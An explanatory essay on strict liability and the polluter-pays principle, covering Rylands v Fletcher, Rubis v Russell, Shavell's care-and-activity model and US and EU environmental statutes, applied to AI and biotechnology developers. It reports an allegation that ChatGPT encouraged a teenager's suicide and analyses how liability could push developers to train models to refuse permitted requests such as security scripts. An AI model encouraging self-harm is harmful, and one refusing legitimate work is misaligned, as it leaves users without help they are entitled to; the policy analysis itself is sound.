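# Strict Liability and the Polluter-Pays Principle for Developers of High-Risk AI and Biotechnology

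## What do strict liability and the polluter-pays principle mean?

Strict liability is a legal rule that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. The polluter-pays principle is an environmental policy under which whoever creates pollution or a similar danger bears the cost of preventing and repairing the harm. English judges developed the leading rule of strict liability for dangerous things in the 1860s, in a dispute over a flooded coal mine. Governments adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972, partly to stop one another from subsidising their own industries. Some legal scholars now want courts to hold AI developers strictly liable, and the question of whether to do so also arises for firms and laboratories that work with engineered organisms.

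Suppose a construction firm has to blast through rock to build a road. It hires licensed blasters, calculates the explosive charge correctly, lays heavy mats over the rock and clears the street. One stone still flies out and smashes a neighbour's roof, which costs $20,000 to repair.

Tort law determines who pays. It allows a person who suffers a wrongful injury to claim compensation from whoever is responsible. Its default rule is negligence, which makes people liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes this care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract between them. The blasting firm took reasonable care, so under negligence the neighbour (or the neighbour's insurer) pays for the roof. Under strict liability the firm pays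 the $20,000, and the mats and the licences are no defence.

A negligence inquiry also examines only some of the choices that create a risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In the blasting case, a court would look closely at the mats and the size of the charge, but would probably never consider whether the firm could have dug the rock out by machine.

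Proving carelessness can also be expensive. The neighbour would have to find out what the firm did that morning and compare it with what good blasters do, which usually means hiring an expert. Lord Leggatt made this point in *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell* (2026), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries. He wrote that a householder suing a fuel company might be unable to get any remedy if required to prove negligence.

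### What the claimant still has to prove

Under strict liability, the neighbour does not have to prove that the firm was careless. The neighbour must still prove that the firm's blast threw the stone that broke the roof, how much the damage comes to, and that the harm is of the kind that makes blasting dangerous. Weil describes the liability as covering all foreseeable harms that arise from the inherently dangerous nature of the activity. Damage from flying rock qualifies. If the firm's van knocks down a fence while delivering food to the crew, the neighbour must prove negligence, because driving a van is no more dangerous when a blasting firm owns it.

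In English law the firm keeps some defences too, and they go to causation rather than to care: it escapes liability if the real cause was the claimant's own act, the act of a third party, or an extraordinary natural event. (The third-party defence is an awkward one for anyone hoping to apply the rule to AI, where a user's misuse will often be the immediate cause of the harm.)

A claim can fail on causation alone, as the litigation in *Rubis* shows. Lillian Russell owned a property across the road from a petrol station in Nassau. A leak in 1994 contaminated her soil and well. Another began at the station in late 2012, and about 24,000 gallons escaped before it was repaired. Russell sued the station's owner, Rubis. The trial judge awarded her $692,825 for both leaks, but the Court of Appeal cut this to $159,450 after ruling that Rubis was not liable for the 1994 leak.

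The Privy Council agreed that Rubis was strictly liable for any damage the 2012 leak had done to her land, but it set aside the award because neither lower court had determined whether any of that fuel had reached her. Maps drawn from monitoring wells showed the new contamination stopping short of her property. A sample taken by her own expert contained toluene, a component of petrol, at about one three-thousandth of the level he gave as a cautious threshold for clean-up. More than 13 years after the leak, the Privy Council sent the question back to the trial court and advised both sides to settle, since their legal costs must already have far exceeded anything she could realistically recover.

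### Dangerous activities, defective products and employees

Lawyers use the word "strict" for several rules that work differently, and small changes to the blasting story bring out the differences.

In the original version, the firm pays because it was blasting. American law classifies blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning an uncommon activity that stays highly risky even when done carefully. Keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area are other standard examples.

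If the stone flew because a factory had assembled the detonator badly, the neighbour could claim from the manufacturer under product liability, which is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. This time the neighbour would have to prove the defect. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mix of strict standards and standards closer to negligence that varies from state to state. The standard for faulty assembly is strict. The standard for a faulty design is generally closer to negligence, because the court has to ask whether the maker should have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. Arguing that the manufacturer's business is abnormally dangerous usually wouldn't help the neighbour either, because courts typically refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object, such as dynamite,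 once the object has left its control.

Finally, suppose one of the firm's workers forgot the mats. The firm must pay even if it chose and trained that worker carefully, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It is strict only for the employer, because the claimant must still show that the worker was at fault.

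### *Rylands v Fletcher*

In 1860 John Rylands hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for his mill. Under the site were disused mine shafts that had been filled with soil. The engineer and contractor seem to have noticed the shafts, but did not take as much care as they could have. When the reservoir filled, water burst down through one of the shafts, ran along the old workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Rylands knew nothing about the danger and was not negligent himself, but the courts made him pay for the damage.

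The first court to consider these facts thought Fletcher had no claim, but the next court reversed that decision in 1866. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote that a person who brings onto land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". He thought this was fair because the neighbour had done nothing, and no harm could have happened had the owner not brought the thing there. The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where Lord Cranworth held the owner responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns added that the rule covered "non-natural" uses of land, and courts have argued about the meaning of that phrase ever since.

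Courts have also disagreed about whether to keep the rule. Australia discarded it in 1994. New Zealand and Canada still apply it, and American courts developed it into their general rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which has its own multi-factor test. In England, the House of Lords kept it but narrowed it, for example by limiting damages to types of harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

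The most recent major restatement, *Rubis*, goes the other way. The company argued that storing petrol under a petrol station is an ordinary use of land because petrol stations are everywhere in Nassau. Many American courts have accepted this argument, but the Privy Council rejected it. In its view, the rule applies where an activity is specialised, only a small proportion of people carry it on, and an escape would be exceptionally dangerous, however familiar the business has become. It also treated as irrelevant whether careful operators could have made the activity safe, a factor that counts in the United States. English courts treat Privy Council rulings as persuasive rather than binding, but if they follow this one, a dangerous technology would not cease to be subject to strict liability merely because it became common.

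The decision also helps identify who has to pay. Rubis had leased the station to another company, which owned the petrol. Rubis was still liable because it had required its tenant to run a petrol station and sell only Rubis fuel, and had kept control over repairs to the tanks. The test is who brought the danger to the site and kept it there on their own account, and more than one party can meet it.

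It remains unclear whether the rule covers personal injury. In 2003 two of the judges in the House of Lords suggested that it protects only interests in land, which would leave injured people to prove negligence. The Privy Council doubted this and pointed to the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a collapsing tip of colliery waste killed 144 people in 1966, most of them children. If the rule protects only land, the mine's operators would owe compensation without proof of fault for the school building but not for the pupils. The judges left the question open because nobody in *Rubis* had claimed for personal injury. The main worry with an engineered pathogen is that people will fall ill, so the answer could determine whether most victims would have to prove negligence.

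Strict liability does not forbid the activity, so the firm may go on blasting and Rylands could have kept a reservoir. The legal scholar Roderick Bagshaw wrote, in a passage the Privy Council adopted, that the rule concerns who pays when things go wrong, not whether the activity was wrongful. The judges called that idea "closely aligned" with the polluter-pays principle, which came from economics and trade policy rather than from disputes between neighbours.

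### The polluter-pays principle

The blasting firm's price for a road covers wages, fuel and explosives, but it does not cover broken roofs unless somebody makes the firm pay for them. Economists call the broken roof an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. A product whose price leaves out a harmful externality is too cheap, so people buy too much of it and its makers have little reason to change how they make it. EEB's *How to apply the polluter pays principle to the PFAS pollution crisis* (2025), a briefing from a federation of European environmental groups, cites Alfred Marshall's economics textbook of 1890 and Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* of 1920 on this idea.

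*Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972) was the first international statement of the polluter-pays principle. It came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries. OECD members had begun to set pollution standards, which required filters and treatment plants. The OECD recommended that polluters pay for these, so that the price of their goods would include the cost, and that governments not distort trade by subsidising them.

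The OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) points out that the 1972 version of the principle did not require a polluter to pay anything to anyone. A factory satisfied it by buying its own filters without a subsidy. Some people also concluded that a factory that met its permit owed nothing for the pollution the permit still allowed. Strict liability as stated in *Rylands* is much more demanding, because a defendant who has taken every precaution still owes for the damage.

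The OECD's *Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) extended the principle to accidents at hazardous installations such as chemical plants, but excluded nuclear sites, military sites and hazardous-waste repositories. Operators were to pay for reasonable measures that the authorities required before an accident (safer equipment, emergency plans) and after one (containing the spill, cleaning the river, restoring its ecology). This version of the principle did not cover compensation for victims' economic losses. If a plant poisoned a river, the operator would pay for the clean-up, but a fisherman who had lost a season's income would have to seek compensation under national liability law.

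The wording had become broader by the time of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 16, the polluter should, in principle, "bear the cost of pollution", which on its face covers damage as well as preventive measures such as filters. But the principle is heavily qualified: governments "should endeavour" to promote this, with due regard to the public interest and without distorting trade. The declaration addresses compensation for victims separately in Principle 13, under which states are to develop national law on liability.

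The principle has had treaty status in Europe since 1987. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in the European Union's (2012) consolidated text, requires environmental policy to rest on several principles, among them "that the polluter should pay", but does not define the polluter or the payment. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the Polluter Pays Principle (PPP)* (2026), a review of how EU law applies the principle, uses a wide definition that includes damage to health, ecosystems and the economy. The Commission found that polluters meet almost all the costs of prevention and control, which are the costs that the narrow 1972 meaning covers. Under the wide definition they pay a much smaller share, covering less than half of the harm even for air pollution and greenhouse gases, where their payments come closest to it.

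The principle establishes who should bear a cost, but governments can choose how to impose it. A government could tax the blasting firm for every tonne of explosive, or charge it a permit fee that pays for inspectors. It could make all blasting firms pay a levy into an industry fund that repairs roofs. Or it could let the courts hold the firm strictly liable. Under the OECD's 1989 text, fees, taxes, insurance and pooled funds are all consistent with the principle. Negligence law also makes polluters pay, but only if they were careless.

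Each method has a different weakness. A tax can cover harm that nobody can trace to a particular blast, but someone must estimate the harm in advance, and the money goes to the treasury unless the law sends it to the neighbour. A fund can pay the neighbour without anyone establishing whose stone it was, but a careful firm may end up paying for damage done by a reckless one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the actual loss after it happens, and the money goes to the person who suffered it. But that person must prove where the harm came from, which Ms Russell has not yet managed to do with petrol from across the road.

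The basic argument for applying these rules to AI and biotechnology is that both create the same externality. A company that trains a powerful model or releases an engineered organism keeps the profits, while much of the risk falls on people who have no dealings with the company. If the company does not have to pay for the harm, it will tend to take too much risk. Weil adds that a negligence rule will not fix this for AI, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make the most advanced systems safe, so a developer could follow every established practice, cause serious harm and owe nothing.

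## How does paying for every harm change a developer's choices?

A developer decides how carefully to build and test each model, which economists call its care level, and how many models to release and how widely, which they call its activity level. Both decisions affect how much harm its models do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how each liability rule affects each decision, and the economic arguments about AI liability still build on his analysis.

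Suppose a firm does something risky *a* times and spends *x* on care each time. Each time there is a chance *p(x)* of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, *p(x)H*, which is the average harm per occasion if the firm did this over and over. If the activity as a whole is worth *B(a)* to the firm, the net gain to society is

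*B(a) − a[x + p(x)H]*

The bracket is the full cost of doing the thing once. Society does best if the firm picks the care level that makes the bracket as small as possible, and then carries on for as long as one more occasion is worth more to it than the bracket. (Shavell's own version is a bit more general, but he suggests a case like this one as a convenient way to think about it.)

In this simplified model, courts measure care perfectly and cost nothing to run, victims can always show who hurt them, and a liable firm can always pay. In reality, a large enough disaster would cost more than the firm has.

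### A release worth $5 million

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. If the release causes an accident, it will cost other people $100 million. The developer can spend nothing, $2 million, or $5 million on care.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under negligence | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
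|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m | $2m | $6m |
| $5m | 3% | $3m | $8m | $5m | $8m |

Spending $2 million is best. It removes $6 million of expected harm, whereas the next $3 million removes only $1 million more.

A strictly liable developer pays for its own precautions and for any accident, so its costs are the same as society's and it spends the $2 million. Under negligence, a court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents will treat $2 million as reasonable care. The developer therefore also spends $2 million, because it then owes no damages, whereas if it spent less it would expect to pay $10 million.

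Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining 4% chance of an accident, which represents $4 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm. Suppose the release is worth $5 million to the developer. Under negligence it costs the developer $2 million, so the developer goes ahead and expects a $3 million profit. Everyone else expects to lose $4 million, so society is $1 million worse off on average. Under strict liability the release would cost the developer $6 million, so the developer drops the plan.

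Driving has the same structure. In an example from Shavell (2018), *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, a trip costs the driver $50 in care and imposes $70 of expected harm on other people. The trip should happen only if it is worth more than $120, but a careful driver under a negligence rule will take every trip worth more than $50.

Much of strict liability's effect on a business comes through prices. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who are strictly liable to pedestrians raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, and people take fewer taxis. A strictly liable AI developer would likewise charge more for a riskier model, and some customers would buy a safer one or do without, even if nobody at the company had decided that the riskier model was too dangerous.

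A court applying negligence could get some of this effect by requiring more care than is worthwhile. If it required the $5 million programme, the developer would comply, because spending only $2 million and being liable for the remaining harm would cost it $6 million. It would then drop any release worth less than $5 million. But every release that went ahead would cost society $8 million instead of $6 million. Shavell shows that a court limited to negligence should usually accept some of this waste, since it has no other way to reduce the activity.

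### Who the victims are

The analysis so far assumes that victims are strangers who can do nothing to protect themselves. When victims can protect themselves, strict liability is no longer clearly the better rule. Pedestrians who expect drivers to compensate them have less reason to avoid walking along dangerous roads, even if they lose compensation when they are careless. To get both activity levels right, drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the size of the loss can solve this problem. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it matters more to restrain.

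The victims of an engineered pathogen, or of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital, are people going about ordinary life, and it seems to make little sense to want them to do less of it. Shavell adds that people facing death or serious injury already have strong reasons to be careful, whether or not they would be compensated, though this is less true when only their property is at risk.

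Whether customers need strict liability depends on how well they understand the risk. In the 1980 model, customers who understand a product's risk add it to the price when deciding whether to buy, so a negligence rule produces the right level of sales too. Customers who underestimate the risk buy too much under negligence, and strict liability corrects this by including the risk in the price. Strict liability therefore matters much less for a bank that tests a model thoroughly before using it in its own back office than for a teenager talking to a chatbot or someone harmed by a model they have never used.

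### Precautions that courts cannot see

The result that both rules produce the same care assumes the court knows what the developer did and should have done. Shavell thinks courts often know neither. They may misjudge what a precaution costs or achieves and set the standard too low or too high. They may never learn that a precaution existed. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because it expects nobody could prove in court that it needed a new one.

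Suppose the developer could also spend $500,000 rechecking odd results from its internal tests, which would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 3% and expected harm by $1 million. If no court would ever learn of the odd results, a developer under negligence gains nothing from rechecking them, because it already meets the standard of care and owes nothing either way. A strictly liable developer would spend $500,000 to reduce its expected liability by $1 million, and the court needs to know only how much harm occurred.

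Safety research may be the most important example for AI. Shavell noted in 1980 that if courts do not count research into safer technology as part of reasonable care, firms will do too little of it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) applies this to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The most valuable precautions for these systems have mostly yet to be invented, and a developer that expects to pay for any harm its systems cause has a reason to look for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues, to whom Weil is responding, favour a smaller role for tort law but accept that strict liability has this advantage.

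I expect this to matter more for AI than for blasting, where the good precautions are old and well known. But it works only if developers expect victims to trace the harm back to them. Suppose victims could do so for only 30% of accidents. A strictly liable developer that spends nothing on care expects to pay $3 million in damages. If it spends $2 million on care, it still expects to pay $1.2 million in damages, for a total of $3.2 million, so it spends nothing. Under negligence, spending $2 million on care still removes all its liability, so it takes care to avoid the expected $3 million in damages.

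Developers pay only for harms that can be traced to them, so strict liability gives them a reason to prefer releases that are hard to trace. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, gives the example of a cyberattack. If the attacker used a model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs may show it. If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, the victims may never find out which model it was. The open release is riskier but less likely to lead to a successful claim. Negligence and strict liability both create this incentive, but only negligence makes the developer weigh it against the chance that a jury will call the riskier form of release careless.

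### Benefits that go to other people

In the basic model, strict liability discourages only activities that cost more than they are worth, so the common complaint that it discourages useful ones does not apply. The developer dropped the release worth $5 million because it would have cost $6 million, and society was better off without it.

Now suppose the release would also bring $3 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as researchers who build on the model or security teams who use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software. The release is worth $8 million in total and costs $6 million, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable developer still compares its own $5 million with the $6 million and cancels the release. Under negligence, the developer compares $5 million with $2 million and releases the model, which this time is the right result.

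Strict liability makes a developer carry all the costs of its activity even though it collects only some of the benefits. The law professor Keith Hylton put the benefits that go to others at the centre of the choice between strict liability and negligence in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), and Ramakrishnan makes them a main ground for preferring negligence for AI. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely, like those of the internet or the computer. Vaccines also benefit people who pay the manufacturer nothing, because a vaccinated person protects others, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market or held down their production.

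Shavell accepts part of this. Ideally the developer would pay for the harm it leaves behind minus the benefits it gives away, which in the example is $4 million minus $3 million, or $1 million. Under strict liability it pays $4 million and under negligence it pays nothing, so neither amount is right. Shavell agrees that large outside benefits favour negligence if a court must choose between the two rules and no other policy is available.

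How far each rule errs depends on the size of the outside benefits. Suppose there are many possible releases like this one, differing only in their value to the developer. If the outside benefits are $3 million, a release should go ahead when the developer values it at more than $3 million. Strict liability stops all those worth between $3 million and $6 million, which is a big loss, while negligence wrongly allows only a few, worth between $2 million and $3 million. If the outside benefits are $1 million, the cut-off should be $5 million, and strict liability makes the smaller error. It wrongly stops releases worth between $5 million and $6 million, while negligence wrongly allows all those worth between $2 million and $5 million.

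Shavell's solution is to add a subsidy to strict liability. If the government pays the developer $3 million for the outside benefits and the courts hold the developer strictly liable, the developer compares $8 million with $6 million and makes the right decision. Adding the same subsidy to negligence would make things worse, because the developer would be paid for the benefits to outsiders and still not pay for the harm. Weil makes the same argument for AI and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that benefit outsiders. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. In Weil's view, excusing developers from paying for some of the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one, because a developer gains most from it when its model is most dangerous.

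### Why a subsidy may not stop refusals

Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the right subsidy, given how many unpredictable uses a general-purpose model has. Even a generous subsidy for AI development would also leave one kind of damage in place, because a developer makes many smaller decisions about what its model will and won't do.

Suppose a user asks for a script that checks a network for security holes. If one such request in a million leads to an attack that causes $1 million in harm, each answer carries $1 of expected harm. If the developer earns 10 cents per answer, strict liability makes it lose 90 cents on average each time the model answers, so it will train the model to refuse. Giving the company $3 million for releasing the model would not change that incentive, because it receives the money whether or not the model answers. Under negligence, the developer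 owes nothing if answering is reasonable, and it keeps its 10 cents. A subsidy could fix the problem under strict liability only if it rewarded particular answers in particular circumstances, and someone would have to decide which answers qualified. Ramakrishnan doesn't expect any legislature to set up such a scheme soon, and argues that until one does, courts should not choose a liability rule as though the scheme existed.

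The same problem arises when users ask about safe doses of a common medicine, or when a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Paying for every harm could also affect which markets a company enters. Selling to businesses might become more attractive than running a public chatbot, because some members of the public are mentally ill and could come to harm.

This is a good argument against relying on general subsidies, but a weaker one against strict liability than it first seems. If the script is worth $50 to the user, the user would pay an extra dollar for it, and a developer that charged by the request could add that dollar to the price, as Shavell's taxi drivers do. The developer does better to refuse only when it cannot charge for the risk, as with a free chatbot or a flat monthly fee, or when most of the benefit goes to someone other than the user. A developer could also find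 out more about who is asking. OpenAI already lets users verify their identity to do higher-risk cybersecurity work with its models, and strict liability would make such schemes more valuable. Some useful answers would still disappear, particularly for people who can't pay or would rather not identify themselves.

A negligence rule does not fully avoid the problem either. Courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive, so a developer may refuse a reasonable request just to stay out of court. Ramakrishnan concedes this, but points out that judges in negligence cases can dismiss whole categories of claim early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care.

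One compromise would apply strict liability only to harm from exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave harm from other capabilities, such as sending bulk email, to negligence. By the arithmetic above, strict liability should work best for the exceptionally dangerous capabilities, because the remaining harm is likely to be large compared with the outside benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that many capabilities fall in between. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, so classifying it would require weighing its risks against its benefits, which a negligence court would do anyway. This objection seems right about software but is less persuasive about pathogens, where defenders benefit much less from general access to the capability.

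### Can releasing a model be negligent?

So far the example has assumed that a court applying negligence considers the $2 million of care but not the decision to release. Weil's manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) argues that negligence law does work this way, and that this is a fundamental limit. In the passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court would be unable to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

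Ramakrishnan replies that the missing precaution could be not releasing the model. Whether a decision counts as care or as activity depends largely on how one describes it. Releasing a model with a substantial chance of dangerous behaviour can be described as "too much releasing" or, just as easily, as carelessness in developing and releasing models. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural.

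There is precedent for the idea that some activities are too dangerous to carry on at all. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also notes that judges usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors are unlikely to be impressed by a company that says it released a model it had no idea how to make safe, and they might well award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish or deter.

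Weil's claim is too strong if it means that courts can never find a developer negligent for deciding to release a model, and Shavell's work only partly supports it. Shavell explained in 1980 that courts leave activity levels out of reasonable care because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. He expected courts to consider activity levels when the right answer is easy to see, and judging one release of one model is much more manageable than judging a lifetime of driving.

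But the question is still hard unless the release was plainly reckless. To find the $5 million release careless, a jury would have to conclude that an accident was 4% likely after proper precautions, and that the model's total value to the developer and everyone else was less than $6 million. This would be easy if the remaining chance of an accident were 40%. At 4%, the jury would need detailed evidence about profits and benefits to strangers, and a modest error would change the verdict. *Lance* also sets a demanding test. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is very different from a general-purpose model that millions of people find useful and that occasionally causes terrible harm. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, which judges often follow, notes that negligence claims against an entire activity are uncommon.

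Early lawsuits only partly fit Ramakrishnan's account. He found no case over a model's dangerous misbehaviour in which the developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have said that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI did so when the family of Adam Raine sued it after the teenager died by suicide, allegedly with encouragement from ChatGPT. The company pointed to its testing before release and its safeguards. If a jury accepts such a defence, the family recovers nothing in negligence, even if the model did what they allege. A developer that can argue its decision to release was reasonable does not need to argue that a court cannot review that decision.

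Sometimes the decision will have been reasonable. With $3 million of outside benefits, releasing the model was the right choice, and a perfectly informed negligence court would agree. But the release still carries a 4% chance of a $100 million accident. If that accident happens, the victims bear the loss under negligence, whereas strict liability would put it on the developer.

Even if courts judged every release correctly, too many firms would still enter the market, a problem the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out in work that Shavell cites. If each firm only has to keep its own activity reasonable and never pays for the harm that remains, the business looks more profitable than it really is. For AI, this would mean too many developers, even if each could defend all of its releases in court.

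## How does environmental law make polluters pay?

Strict liability makes polluters pay only when the victim can identify the polluter and the polluter has the money. Polluters may dissolve their companies, go bankrupt or dump waste at shared sites, where it is hard to tell whose waste caused the harm. Statutes in the United States and the European Union address these problems, and they differ most in what happens when the polluter runs out of money.

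### Superfund

From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the local school board for a dollar, and a neighbourhood grew up around the site. By 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements, and hundreds of families had to leave. In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund after the trust fund it created.

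Under section 107 of the Act, in the U.S. Code, four groups are liable when a hazardous substance escapes from a site, however careful they were:

- the site's present owner and operator
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went in
- anyone who arranged for the waste to go there
- any haulier who chose the site

A company can owe money for waste that someone else buried on its land decades earlier, although Congress has eased the rules for some lenders, recyclers and buyers.

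These parties pay for the clean-up, for damage to natural resources such as rivers and fisheries, and for official studies of local people's health. The payments do not cover people who fell ill, who have to bring an ordinary tort claim instead.

The defences are narrow. A defendant avoids liability if it proves that the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or the act of an unconnected third party. The third-party defence fails if the third party had a contract with the defendant, so a factory cannot blame the haulier it hired. Even if the third party was unconnected, the defendant must show that it took due care and guarded against the third party's foreseeable acts.

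Courts have read joint and several liability into Section 107 of the Act, though the section does not use the phrase. This rule lets a victim (here usually the government) collect the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. If five firms each sent a fifth of the waste to a dump that costs $50 million to clean up, and four of them have since dissolved, the fifth owes the full $50 million. It could sue the others for their shares if they still existed.

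The surviving firm can reduce its bill to $10 million if it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern v United States* (2009), the Supreme Court let two railway companies pay only 9% of the cost of cleaning up a site in California, because they had owned a small part of the land for part of the time. The main polluter had gone out of business, so most of the remaining cost fell on the public. The choice between joint liability and liability by share therefore determines who pays the missing polluters' shares.

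Courts also apply the Act to waste that firms dumped before 1980, often legally. The main exception is damage to natural resources that happened entirely before the Act. Retroactive liability cannot change how carefully firms disposed of waste in the past. The argument for it is that someone has to pay for the cleanup, and it seems fairer to charge the firms that saved money on disposal than to charge taxpayers.

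For most sites, the Act does not limit liability for clean-up costs but caps other damages at $50 million. The cap does not apply if the release resulted from wilful misconduct or wilful negligence, if its main cause was a breach of safety rules that the company knew about, or if the company refuses to cooperate with officials. A company that ignores a clean-up order without good reason can owe punitive damages of up to three times what the fund spent as a result.

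When no solvent polluter remains, the fund can pay. Taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals originally supplied most of its money, but they expired at the end of 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Superfund*, a summary of the law for members of Congress, describes how general tax revenue paid for a growing share of the programme as the fund ran down. Congress brought back the chemical tax in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023, after more than 25 years in which the public paid for much of the cleanup at sites with no solvent polluter.

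The industry taxes apply the polluter-pays principle to groups of firms rather than individual ones. A careful chemical company pays the same rate per ton as a careless one. Oil companies also pay, even though the Act generally excludes petroleum spills, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Congress addressed the largest petroleum spills in a separate law.

### The Oil Pollution Act

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*, the Act makes one "responsible party" strictly liable for removing the oil and for the resulting damage. For a ship this is the owner or operator, and for an offshore well it is usually the company that holds the lease. The defences are much the same as Superfund's.

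The Act covers more kinds of loss than Superfund does. A fisherman who loses a season's income because of a spill can claim it, although he never owned the fish. The Act also covers damage to property and natural resources, and tax revenue that a government loses. It does not cover personal injury, so an injured worker has to claim under other laws.

In exchange for this broad liability, companies got a cap. Section 2704 of the U.S. Code sets the base figures, which regulators have since raised for inflation. The operator of an offshore well pays all removal costs plus up to $75 million in damages. The operator of an onshore facility pays up to $350 million for removal costs and damages combined. For large tankers, the cap is $3,000 per ton for a ship with a single hull and $1,900 per ton for one with a double hull, which is less likely to leak. A double hull therefore lowers the cap for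 a 50,000-ton tanker from $150 million to $95 million.

The cap does not apply if the company's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill, or if the company or a contractor caused it by breaching a federal safety regulation. The company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or help with the response. An operator is therefore strictly liable up to the cap even if it was careful, and liable for the full amount if it broke the safety rules.

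Operators must also hold financial security, meaning insurance, a bond or a deposit, to show in advance that they can pay for harm. Offshore operators in federal waters generally need at least $35 million in security, and regulators can demand up to $150 million where the risk is greater. Claimants can seek payment directly from the insurer or other guarantor.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund backs up the operator and its insurer. It gets most of its money from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. The fund pays for emergency work before anyone has established who was responsible, then tries to recover the cost. It also pays claims when the spiller is unknown, bankrupt or protected by a liability cap.

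### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed for 87 days. A federal court later found that about 3.2 million barrels had escaped into the Gulf.

At the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, according to the Environmental Law Institute, the operator of an offshore facility had unlimited liability for removal costs, but its liability for damages was capped at $75 million. The trust fund could spend at most $1 billion on one incident. Both amounts were far too small. In June 2010, under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, and it later told the court that it would not rely on the cap. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway.

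BP settled with the federal government and five states in 2016 for up to $20.8 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That included $5.5 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act and up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. By 2018 BP put its total bill for the spill at about $65 billion.

The Act worked in the sense that the polluter paid, and the spill is sometimes cited as proof of the Act's success. But BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world. The $75 million cap would have covered less than 1% of the natural-resource damage alone, and the security an operator had to hold was of the same order. A small exploration firm drilling the same well would probably have gone bankrupt within months, and a finding of gross negligence against it would have been worth very little.

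### The EU's Environmental Liability Directive

European law focuses on repairing environmental damage. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually known as the Environmental Liability Directive, covers significant damage to protected species and habitats, to water, and to land where contamination threatens human health. It does not compensate private victims. A public authority identifies the responsible operator and either requires it to repair the damage or does the work itself and charges the operator for it.

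Operators are strictly liable if their activity is on a list of hazardous activities. The list includes running chemical plants and waste sites, as well as handling and releasing genetically modified organisms, so part of biotechnology is already covered. Other businesses are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault.

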